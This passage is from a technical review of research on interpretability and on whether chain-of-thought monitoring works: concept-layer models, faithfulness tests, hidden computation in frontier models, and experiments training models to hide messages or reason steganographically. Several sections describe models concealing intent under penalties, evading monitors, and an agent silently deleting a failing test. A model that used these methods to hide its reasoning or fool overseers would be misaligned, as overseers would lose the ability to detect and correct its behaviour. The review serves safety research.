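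The separation between the known and unknown parts is the least well supported result. Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than forecast, which is true of the forecast based on compute alone. But the loss was about two and a half times as high as predicted by the forecast based on size and data, which had fitted the small models better. The loss also rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, which had not happened in the company's small-scale tests. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavier masking and less frequent use of true concepts.

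Mid-training added a second penalty, on overlap between the known part and the residual, which the original loss did not constrain. The independence loss fell by 19%, but instruction tuning then raised it by 85% even though the penalties remained. An overseer would therefore have to measure separation again after each stage of training.

### What concept contribution counts

After instruction tuning, the concept contribution of 0.893 leaves an average of about 11% for the residual. The other 89% covers both the known and the unknown parts:

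contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The score would be the same whether human-labelled concepts supplied 80% and unknown ones 9%, or the reverse. A model with no labelled concepts could also score 0.893. The unknown concepts are a side channel under Debot and Marra's definition. Guide Labs names them only after training, and someone then has to test whether each name fits, as with any explanation of an ordinary model.

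A passage's labels are the same for every word in it, so they can't determine by themselves which word comes next. This gives some reason to expect the unknown part to account for much of the next-word prediction. The known activations can vary from word to word, but if they accounted for most of the prediction, they would be worth checking for leakage.

The score has another weakness, which an invented example shows. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens.

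| Token | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| Paris | 2 | 7 | −1 | 8 | 90% |

The softmax gives Rome a probability of 88% because its logit is higher by 2. That whole difference comes from the residual, so the two tokens would be equally likely without the residual. The metric is still 90% for both tokens because it measures the size of each part, regardless of whether that part helps to separate one token from another.

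A version of the Sidechannel Independence Score would avoid both problems. Researchers could replace the residual alone, then the residual and the unknown part together, and count how many predictions change each time. The second count would measure how much the model depends on anything without a human label.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures five conditions for a given kind of explanation:

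1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how much an intervention will change a logit, within a set tolerance.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
4. Interpretation: each variable's description accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

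Leakage violates the fourth condition. In the company's example, a variable named "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, so the first three conditions can hold, but the name omits the gender information that changes with it.

Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition exactly for edits made in the concept layer. Raising a concept's activation by 0.5, with everything else fixed, changes each token's logit by 0.5 times the dot product of the concept's vector and the token's weights. This follows from linearity, so it would hold even if the vector were meaningless. The fourth and fifth conditions are therefore harder to meet, and the same variables must meet both, so counting unknown concepts towards coverage is justified only if their descriptions are also accurate.

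The conditions also don't rule out copies. Suppose "sports" has an accurately named duplicate among the unknown concepts. Removing the labelled "sports" term lowers the logits by exactly the predicted amount, but the duplicate still raises the logits of words about sport. The independence loss targets this problem, although it isn't part of the definition.

Steering did not work reliably at first. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers, which was never done during pretraining. About a third of the 72 concepts tested never became active, however strong the addition. A language model also scored the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and for their quality. Steering scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Guide Labs then trained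 the model on such additions during mid-training, and the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Steering therefore expressed concepts more clearly than prompting did, but the texts were of much lower quality. These tests also don't measure how much the model uses a concept when nobody steers it.

### Removing the residual

To test the residual's effect, Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, so that h̄ = k̂ + û. Validation loss was worse than with the residual throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four, accuracy levelled off near 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over guessing. Concept contribution rose to 1.0, but only because there was no longer a residual to contribute. Guide Labs kept the residual because the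 loss of capability was large and might grow with scale. Marcou and colleagues, by contrast, describe an unconstrained residual as inscrutable and prone to leakage.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier paper from the same company, reported a much smaller drop in performance. Its design had no residual, yet almost matched ordinary models on benchmarks throughout training. One possible reason for the difference is that Guide Labs later compressed the unknown concepts' vectors to save memory. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, û can vary along only 256 of the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions, so without a residual it has much less capacity to represent what the known concepts miss. In a separate test, this compression lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 because the model relied more on its residual. Training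 an uncompressed version without a residual would show how much of the drop in HellaSwag performance comes from the compression.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B also had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because training randomly dropped the residual, which prepares a model to work without it, but still let the model use the residual while it was learning. Developers may therefore be able to phase out the residual late in training. Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a drop in precision, though, so a test of this should also measure the loss on ordinary text.

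Even the models without a residual kept their unknown concepts, so none of these tests measures how much worse a language model predicts when it can use only labelled concepts. The drop would probably be much larger than in these tests, because those concepts don't capture everything needed to choose the next word.

### Flags that a model came to rely on

Designers may not need to close every other channel if training can make a model rely on the labelled variables. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in the hidden states of Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. These dimensions served as flags for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. The other 3,056 remained free, so the model could have set the flags correctly without using them.

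Ye and Cui trained the model in two stages. In the first, they wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer while the model learned to predict text. In the second, they stopped doing this and added a penalty on the squared distance between the model's own flag values and the correct ones.

Afterwards, changing the flags changed what the model wrote. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it responded to a request for a funny story with one about an owl and a squirrel. With "animals" off and "programming" on, it wrote about recursion when asked for its favourite animal.

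Ye and Cui also trained linear probes to detect the five subjects without using the flags. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% in the original model to 71.9%, while accuracy for finance, a subject without a flag, fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Their explanation is that once the flags reliably supply a feature, a second copy wastes space the model could use for something else.

The design didn't force the model to use its flags, but the first stage strongly encouraged it to, because the flags were always correct during that stage. Ye and Cui did not train a version without that stage, so their results don't separate its effect from the pressure for efficiency. Debot and Marra's models, which never received the true concepts in this way, relied heavily on side channels they didn't need. The teacher forcing in Steerling-8B and Espinosa Zarlenga's L_int loss also supply true values in a fixed place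 during training, which may be what these more encouraging results have in common.

The flags didn't eliminate the copies either. A probe could still detect programming 93.2% of the time from the other dimensions, and information that a linear probe can't find may also remain. The evidence for control is a set of sample texts, with no count of how often the flags work. As with steering, the samples don't show how much the model relies on its flags when nobody sets them.

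Perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to only 11.16 with 16 flags, but to 12.22 with 128. The method also reserves at least one dimension for each concept, so a hidden state of 3,072 numbers cannot fit a concept list as long as Steerling-8B's.

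## Behavioural tests of whether written reasoning carries the computation

Most language models have no concept layer, so the chain of thought is the only readable stage before their answers. It is a weaker bottleneck than a concept layer because the answer is a function f(q, c) of both the question q and the written text c. The model may even have computed the answer by the last word of the question. It could then retrieve that answer from its earlier activations when it produces the answer token, whatever the chain of thought contains.

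Researchers can look for this without examining any activations. They change the text or the question and record what happens to the answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

Suppose the question is how many eggs remain when a shop has 3 boxes of 12 and 5 eggs break. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31." and answers 31. There are four simple tests:

1. Truncation: cut the text after the first sentence, or before it, and make the model answer at once. Count how often the answer stays the same.
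2. Corruption: change 36 to 38 and let the model continue. If it relies on the text, it should answer 33.
3. Filler: replace the text with a row of dots of the same length. The model has as many tokens to compute over but no working to read.
4. Accuracy: put many questions to the model with and without written working, and compare the scores.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues brought these tests together in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The written text changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on some sets of school science questions. Filler did not improve accuracy. On most tasks, larger models depended on their text less than smaller ones did.

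If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is truncated, the model could have done without the removed text, but it may still have used it in the original run. The accuracy comparison has a similar limit. If a model gets 95% of questions right with working and 90% without, the working must have changed the result on at least 5% of questions. On the rest, the model may or may not have used the working to reach its answer.

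Corruption comes closer to testing what the model uses, because the rest of the text stays in place. An answer of 33 shows that the altered number affected the result. An answer of 31 is harder to interpret, because the model may have either not used the text or corrected the error. A written correction shows which of these happened. Without one, the model must have obtained the right product without writing it out, which is evidence of hidden computation. The model would not have written the edited text itself, so some changes in its answers may be reactions to unfamiliar input.

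### Planted hints

Another kind of test deliberately biases a model's answer and checks whether its written reasoning mentions the bias. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a series of solved multiple-choice questions, rearranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. This bias and similar ones lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias mentioned it.

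A model can do well on truncation and corruption tests but badly on this test. The hint may shape the written argument, which may then determine the answer. In that case the text carries the computation but omits the hint that influenced it.

Current versions of these tests use a second model, the monitor, as the reader. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), for example, added answer hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The monitor had to detect the hint's influence from the chain of thought, without seeing the final answer. Other tests in the same test suite use stored information about a user that could sway a recommendation, or suggestions that encourage a wrong moral judgement.

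Scoring such a test takes some care, because a model may have reached the same answer without the hint. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that allows for this. The hint is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. Let p₁ be the model's accuracy with the hint and p₀ its accuracy without. The smallest share of right answers that must be due to the hint is

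R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The score is m/R, capped at 1, where m is the share of right answers whose text credits the hint. For example, if the hint raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, R is 0.5. If the text credits the hint in 30% of the right answers, the score is 0.6. If it does so in 50% or more, the score is 1.

The score counts mentions of the hint without checking that they occur in the runs where the hint mattered. It is also noisy for a single question. Wang and colleagues ran each test case four times and kept only questions where the hint appeared to help. If a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time, the hint will still appear to help on 36% of such questions, given four runs with the hint and four without. When comparing three versions of a model, they required the hint to help in all three, which would cut this to about 5%.

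### Measured growth in hidden computation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

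One AISI test measures the hardest mathematics problems that models can solve without written working, rated by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). No model that AISI had tested before solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

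*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token and confirmed it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They ran 37 benchmarks and, for the 31 with short answers, fitted a curve relating the success rate to the time each task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

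The first fit put Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours, but this estimate was unreliable because Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks and there were too few long tasks to show the limit of its ability. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

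A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumed zeros. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail longer ones. Varying the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

The 80% horizon depends much less on that assumption. It was 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them. The slope of the second fit shows why the two horizons are so far apart. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the predicted success rate, corrected for guessing, is

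1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554).

This gives success rates of 80% at 1.5 minutes, 50% at 18.7 minutes and 26% at two hours. So Astra can sometimes do long tasks without writing, but it is reliable only on short ones. Its performance also varies a lot between subjects. Its 50% horizon was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics but 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle.

Filler has also started to improve accuracy. The researchers added a string of counting numbers to the question and measured the change, again correcting for guessing.

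| Benchmark | Accuracy without filler | Change with 100 numbers | Change with 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +9.5 points | +12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.4% | +3.7 points | +3.7 points |
| Hash (serial reasoning) | 20.4% | +3.9 points | +3.7 points |
| Scheming, numeric answers | 92.5% | −10.4 points | −3.8 points |

On mathematics, adding 500 filler numbers removed more than half of the remaining errors. The numbers carry no information about the problem, so the improvement must come from extra computation that no reader can follow. The 2023 result was different, but that test replaced the model's own working with dots. The last row suggests that filler can also distract a model. By the depth arguments, filler allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

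### What drives the growth

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. If the link is causal, better pretraining will keep increasing hidden computation, even if no developer wants it to.

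The second ability is controllability, which *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* defines as following explicit instructions about what may appear in the reasoning while solving a real task. OpenAI finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The models were told to omit content, so these results don't show how often models do so unprompted. In separate tests, AISI found that recent models more often got past a monitor given only their actions.

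OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that, across 12 models, the relationship between controllability and how much a monitor could learn from the text depended on which instruction the models had to follow and which monitoring test the researchers used. A model that is good at leaving out one kind of content may still write down what an overseer needs.

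Developers' own reports support this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also calls Astra less monitorable, meaning that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour (passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but still found its chain of thought legible and informative.

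### Making the text the only route

If the trouble is that the model can go back to the question, one remedy is to take the question away. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues do this in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024). In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state, and here the written text is the state. Training works like this:

1. The model reads the question q and writes a text c.
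2. The researchers remove the question and its stored activations, and the model estimates the probability of the right answer a from c alone.
3. The reward is log p(a | c) − log p(a | c₀), where c₀ is a text that the untrained model wrote for the same question.
4. Reinforcement learning makes texts with a high reward more likely.

This restores the strict bottleneck, so the answer can only use information about the question that is in the text. Viteri and colleagues found that editing the text generally affected their trained model's predictions more than it affected those of a comparison model trained without the bottleneck.

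But the guarantee covers only what the text contains, not where the model did the computation. In the egg problem, the model could compute 31 internally and write "31 eggs are left." That sentence is enough to predict the answer, so it earns a high reward. Truncation and corruption tests would also show complete reliance on the text, because the model has no other information to answer from. These tests are therefore much less useful once the text is the only route to the answer, and it becomes more useful to compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when it must answer immediately. If it can answer 90% of the questions immediately, the text may only report a result the model had already computed. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a person can understand the text.

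Another drawback of the bottleneck is that the text has to repeat every detail of the question that the answer needs, because the model can't look up details it left out earlier. This is easy for a question about eggs and boxes but much harder for one about a long contract or a large program.

### Looped models and reasoning in vectors

Other designs move computation out of the text. A looped model passes its activations through the same stack of layers several times before it writes a token. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for a total of 192 layers of computation per token. Running them eight times doubles this to 384 without adding parameters.

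This let Wang and colleagues vary depth within one model. They gave Ouro models hints, with instructions not to mention them. When the smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model went from four loops to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score changed little on the other five tasks. Accuracy mostly held up, and changes in accuracy were hardly correlated with changes in the score, so the extra loops did not simply make the model worse. In some examples, the model with more loops treated the user's guess as an independent check on its own result, or did not mention it.

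This is fairly good evidence that added depth can reduce what the text reveals, but only in some tasks and when the prompt asks for concealment. Part of the change may come from running Ouro at eight loops, twice its default. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models were less monitorable overall. That comparison is noisier because the models also differ in their training data.

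The question became pressing in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that Astra uses looping. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist did not deny the report and responded by citing the bound on Astra's depth. Astra is also much more capable than earlier models, so outsiders can't tell how much of its hidden computation comes from looping and how much from better pretraining.

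A looped model still writes tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without writing them. Coconut takes the vector of activations that would normally produce the next token and feeds it back in as the next input. Training starts with written reasoning steps and replaces them with these vectors a few at a time. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model whose vectors each contain 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector can hold 12,288 bits, hundreds of times as much as a written token.

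On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 34.1% right with vectors, 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with neither. On a logic task that requires searching through many possible paths, it got 97.0% right with vectors and 77.5% with written steps. Reasoning in vectors can be better than writing for some problems, so developers have a reason to want it. Truncation, corruption and hint tests need text to cut, edit or read, so they can't be applied to the steps that vectors replace. Davies and Bearman write that no frontier model has been confirmed to reason in vectors.

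### When unfaithful text still helps

These tests arguably set too high a standard. An overseer may not need a full account of how a model reached its answer, only enough to notice that something is wrong. Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring the chain of thought while accepting that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. The evidence partly supports them. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read the reasoning do better than those that see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, the advantage of reading the reasoning can be large.

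This is more reassuring to an overseer when the misbehaviour takes a long series of dependent steps, because a model has to write down its work only in such cases. Hint tests mostly cover easy cases, since adopting a user's guess takes almost no computation. A low score on them shows that a model leaves out things it doesn't need to write, not that it could carry out a long plan without writing down the steps.

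Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about where its hidden computation falls on this scale. One argued that a few minutes' worth of unwritten planning is enough for a model to form a harmful intention and choose an innocent-looking first step, and that it can do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that even an hour's worth is too little for long-term planning if the company monitors the model competently, but found the trend very worrying.

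The 80% horizon supports the second reader's view for now. If a plan needs ten unwritten judgements in a row, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 11% of the time. But an agent that sees the results of its actions can recover from some mistakes, so the plan could succeed more often than that. AISI likewise considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, and sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

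The relevant difficulty is that of the harmful part, which may be far easier than the rest of the task. A coding agent may need thousands of words of written reasoning to repair a program, but deciding to delete a test that keeps failing is simple enough to do without writing anything about it.

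## Training and elicitation experiments on encoded reasoning

A model that can't finish a calculation in its activations has to write some of it down, but the theory doesn't require the writing to be readable by people. Several researchers have therefore prompted or trained models to write unreadable reasoning, to find out how hard it is to learn.

### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

Suppose again that a model must calculate how many eggs remain from 3 boxes of 12 after 5 break. The steps are 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 5 = 31. The table shows four ways the model's text could mislead a reader.

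| Behaviour | What a reader sees | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful text | A readable argument for 31 | An account that doesn't match how the model reached 31 |
| Hidden message | An ordinary answer about gardening | The number 31, which the model already had |
| Openly illegible reasoning | Text that is plainly strange | The number 36, which the model reads back to work out 31 |
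| Steganographic reasoning | An ordinary answer about gardening | The number 36, which the model reads back to work out 31 |

Openly illegible and steganographic reasoning are both encoded reasoning, because the model uses the text to compute. An overseer can notice openly illegible text and stop the model, but has no such warning when the reasoning is steganographic. A hidden message gives no warning either, but it isn't encoded reasoning, because the model doesn't need it to work anything out.

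Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought* that penalising a model's reasoning text can change its wording without removing the reasoning. OpenAI similarly reported that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent.

Skaf and colleagues call the reasoning in their experiments steganographic. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) disagree because the text doesn't pass for writing about something else. They point out that earlier experiments produced hidden messages and openly illegible reasoning under pressures that could occur in real training. Steganographic reasoning might soon follow, so they tested whether models learn it as easily as the other two.

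### A hidden computation inside a visible task

Each of their tests of steganographic reasoning has three parts:

1. The visible task is an ordinary request, such as a mathematics question, which the model answers in normal prose.
2. The hidden task is an unrelated calculation with several dependent steps.
3. A rule tells the model how to record the result of each hidden step in its visible answer.

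To test hidden messages, Schulz and colleagues gave the model the results, so it only had to record them. To test openly illegible reasoning, they removed the visible task. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each visible answer looked, from 1 to 10.

They also switched off the models' own chains of thought and looked for the behaviour in the visible answer, so a failure can't result from a model's poor control over its chain of thought.

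One hidden task was to keep a running total and record its remainder after division by 2 or 3. Like the earlier dial problem, this doesn't require written steps. The other was a version of the cup problem, in which the model follows a ball under one of the five cups. That task requires written steps once the list of shuffles is long enough.

The main measure is encoding accuracy, the share of intermediate results that the researchers could read correctly from the text. High encoding accuracy doesn't prove that the model reasoned through the text, since it could compute every result in its activations and then write them down. Schulz and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's final answers with those it gave without written working, and by altering one recorded value to see what the model wrote next.

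For example, suppose the inputs are 2, 2, 1 and 2, and after each one the model has to record the remainder when the running total is divided by 3. The correct record is 2, 1, 2, 1. If the researchers change the second recorded value to 0, a model that continues from its record will write 1 and then 0, while a model that tracks the total in its activations will still write 2 and then 1.

### Hidden messages come much sooner than hidden reasoning

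Eight frontier models first tried the tasks from a description and two worked examples, with ten hidden steps. Several models could hide messages accurately without looking suspicious, but for steganographic reasoning, almost no combination of model and rule was both accurate and inconspicuous. The models recorded the first few results correctly, then their accuracy fell to chance. This suggests that they worked out a few steps in their activations and never read what they had recorded.

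On the cup task, the models had only a prompt to learn from. None gave better final answers with steganographic reasoning than when answering immediately, and only GPT-5.5 benefited from openly illegible reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, with reinforcement learning, using five hidden steps with two possible values each. The model learned openly illegible reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about a hundred training steps. Steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% encoding accuracy by training step 760. The rewards for hidden messages and steganographic reasoning included the same penalty for looking suspicious, so that penalty can't explain the difference between them. Letting the model design its own rule didn't help.

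The 69% overstates what the model learned. It got the first result right but was near chance from the third onwards. A model that gets two results right and guesses the other three will average

(2 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 70%.

The score is therefore about what one would expect from a model that does two steps in its activations and gains nothing from its written record.

Reinforcement learning can only reward a behaviour that the model happens to try. The researchers therefore also used supervised training on answers that already contained the correct hidden record. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy. For models that never reached 95%, the table gives the total number of training steps and the final accuracy.

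| Model | Remainders, message | Remainders, reasoning | Cups, message | Cups, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Over 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Over 19,000 (50%) |
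| Inkling | 1,000 | Over 2,000 (36%) | – | – |

Openly illegible reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging.

The five failures are weaker evidence than the six successes, because the failed runs may have been too short. Two of them, Qwen on cups and Inkling on remainders, ended after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed, and no successful run was that fast. The other three ran for about ten times as long as messaging, which may still not be enough, because Qwen needed 20 times as long on remainders. Inkling is the largest model in the table, but its short run provides little evidence about whether steganographic reasoning is just as hard for larger models.

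The altered values support the view that the successful models used their records. After the first three or four positions, none of them returned to the true sequence, and most continued from the false value. Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B produced values that fitted neither sequence, so their results depended on the record, but it is less clear that they read it step by step. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence because, as in other corruption tests, an altered record is unfamiliar input.

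### An easier visible task

The results changed when the visible task was a packing puzzle, in which the model had to try several combinations of weighted items and report the best one. The answer is repetitive, and it hardly matters which combinations the model tries.

GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 hidden steps correctly from a prompt alone, while eight other models failed. Its final answer to the hidden task was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

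Having more tokens to compute over could explain part of this 46-point gain but is unlikely to explain all of it. Irrelevant filler also improved GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, but by at most 12.4 points in the tests described earlier.

Reinforcement learning also worked on the packing puzzle. With nine hidden steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to 100% encoding accuracy in about 20 training steps. The researchers rewarded it for each result it recorded correctly, which is more help than a model would get in realistic training. When they rewarded only the final answer, this model stayed at chance. With that same reward, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about eleven times as many parameters, reached 100% by step 30 and learned to record the intermediate results without being rewarded for it. The prompt still explained the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have invented one.

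Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to read its last result, update it, record the new one and continue a sensible visible answer, all at once. Hiding a message and reasoning in openly illegible text each require only some of these steps. In the packing puzzle, the visible answer constrains the model so little that the task is almost the same as openly illegible reasoning. Schulz and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results. If it is right, monitors should pay particular attention to tasks with many arbitrary choices, which are common in AI agents' work.

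Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what models can learn, because the models received clear instructions, dense feedback and hidden tasks much simpler than planning a harmful action. This is a fair argument for the models they trained, but most of those were well below the frontier. They only prompted the frontier models, and prompting is the weakest method. They also note that when only some models succeeded under the same method, it was the more capable ones. There may also be easier rules that they didn't think of.

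### Prompting tests in NEST

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) used only prompts and found a similar gap between messages and reasoning. Its widest test covered 34 models but involved no hidden reasoning. Each model had to hide a given sequence of numbers in its answer to an ordinary question. Claude Opus 4.5 hid four-digit sequences without error 54% of the time and always succeeded with eight single-digit numbers, but it never got a whole 16-digit sequence right.

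Newer models in the Claude Opus family did better than older ones. In a closer look at three frontier models, a monitor missed more than 88% of the hidden messages.

The test of hidden reasoning covered five models and four types of problem, such as arithmetic and mazes, for a total of 18 combinations. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model and kept only problems that it could solve with ordinary written working but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success if it met four conditions:

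- the hidden answer was correct;
- the monitor didn't notice the hidden reasoning;
- the model got the same problem wrong when it answered immediately;
- the model also got it wrong after writing 400 dots as filler.

The success rate was 11% or less in every combination and zero in most. Across the five models, Karpov also counted 25 problems that a model solved with hidden reasoning but not with filler, and 211 where the reverse was true. Hidden reasoning had to meet a stricter standard, since it also had to escape the monitor. Still, it should have succeeded more often if it had given the models much extra ability to compute.

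The filler condition improves on Schulz and colleagues' comparison with immediate answers because it accounts for the benefit of extra tokens. But in prompting tests, a refusal can look like an inability. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the instruction and returned empty answers, so Karpov left it out of the reasoning test. Schulz and colleagues excluded Claude models from most of their prompting tests for the same reason.

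Karpov concludes that frontier models can't yet reason steganographically when prompted. GPT-5.5's success on the packing puzzle shows that this doesn't hold for every visible task, though the same model failed when it had to hide its reasoning in answers to ordinary questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports evaluations indicating that Astra can't reason steganographically. OpenAI infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning. How far that inference holds depends on which visible tasks the evaluations covered. Astra can also do a good deal without written reasoning, so some harmful behaviour would still be possible within that limit.

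Models' poor control over their own chains of thought used to offer some further protection, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called this lack of control reassuring. Astra has significantly more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text.

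### Decoding illegible reasoning from activations

A model's activations may reveal what its text means even when the text is illegible. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in a simple cipher and answer in English. They then tried to recover the reasoning from the activations alone.

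The logit lens passes activations from the middle of a network directly to its final output layer, which shows the word the model would produce if it stopped computing there. In this experiment, that word was often the English meaning of the ciphered word the model was about to write. This happened in the later middle layers, and the match was best around layer 58.

To decode the reasoning, Fang and Marks took the most likely word at each position, keeping only confident readings and dropping repeats. A small language model then turned these fragments into readable paragraphs, and a larger one rated how similar the paragraphs were to the true reasoning on a scale from 0 to 10.

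One of the 50 test questions asked for the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. The decoded fragments included "Roosevelt", "New York City" and "Albany", which are enough to follow the reasoning, but the year appeared only as "190".

Keeping only confident readings gave significantly higher similarity ratings than simpler versions of the method. Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as substantial, but the ratings don't measure what share of the text the method recovered. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly, which measures how well it reasoned in the cipher, not how well the decoding worked.

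The method didn't need the cipher's key, but choosing layer 58 relied on the true translations, which an overseer wouldn't have. This may not matter much, because averaging over nearby layers gave similar results.

A more serious limit is that the model learned the cipher through light training on ciphered versions of reasoning it had originally written in English, so its internal representations may have stayed close to English. Reasoning that developed through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word, and the logit lens could then fail. The experiment also used openly illegible text, so it doesn't show whether the method could find reasoning hidden in ordinary prose. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models usually don't give to outsiders.

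### Strange wording in production models

Some released models already write odd things in their reasoning. Fang and Marks mention reports that GPT-5 used words such as "marinade" for no clear reason.

In March 2026, OpenAI studied how such wording developed during the training of its o3 model. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common during reinforcement learning and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be checking or scoring the model. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these words.

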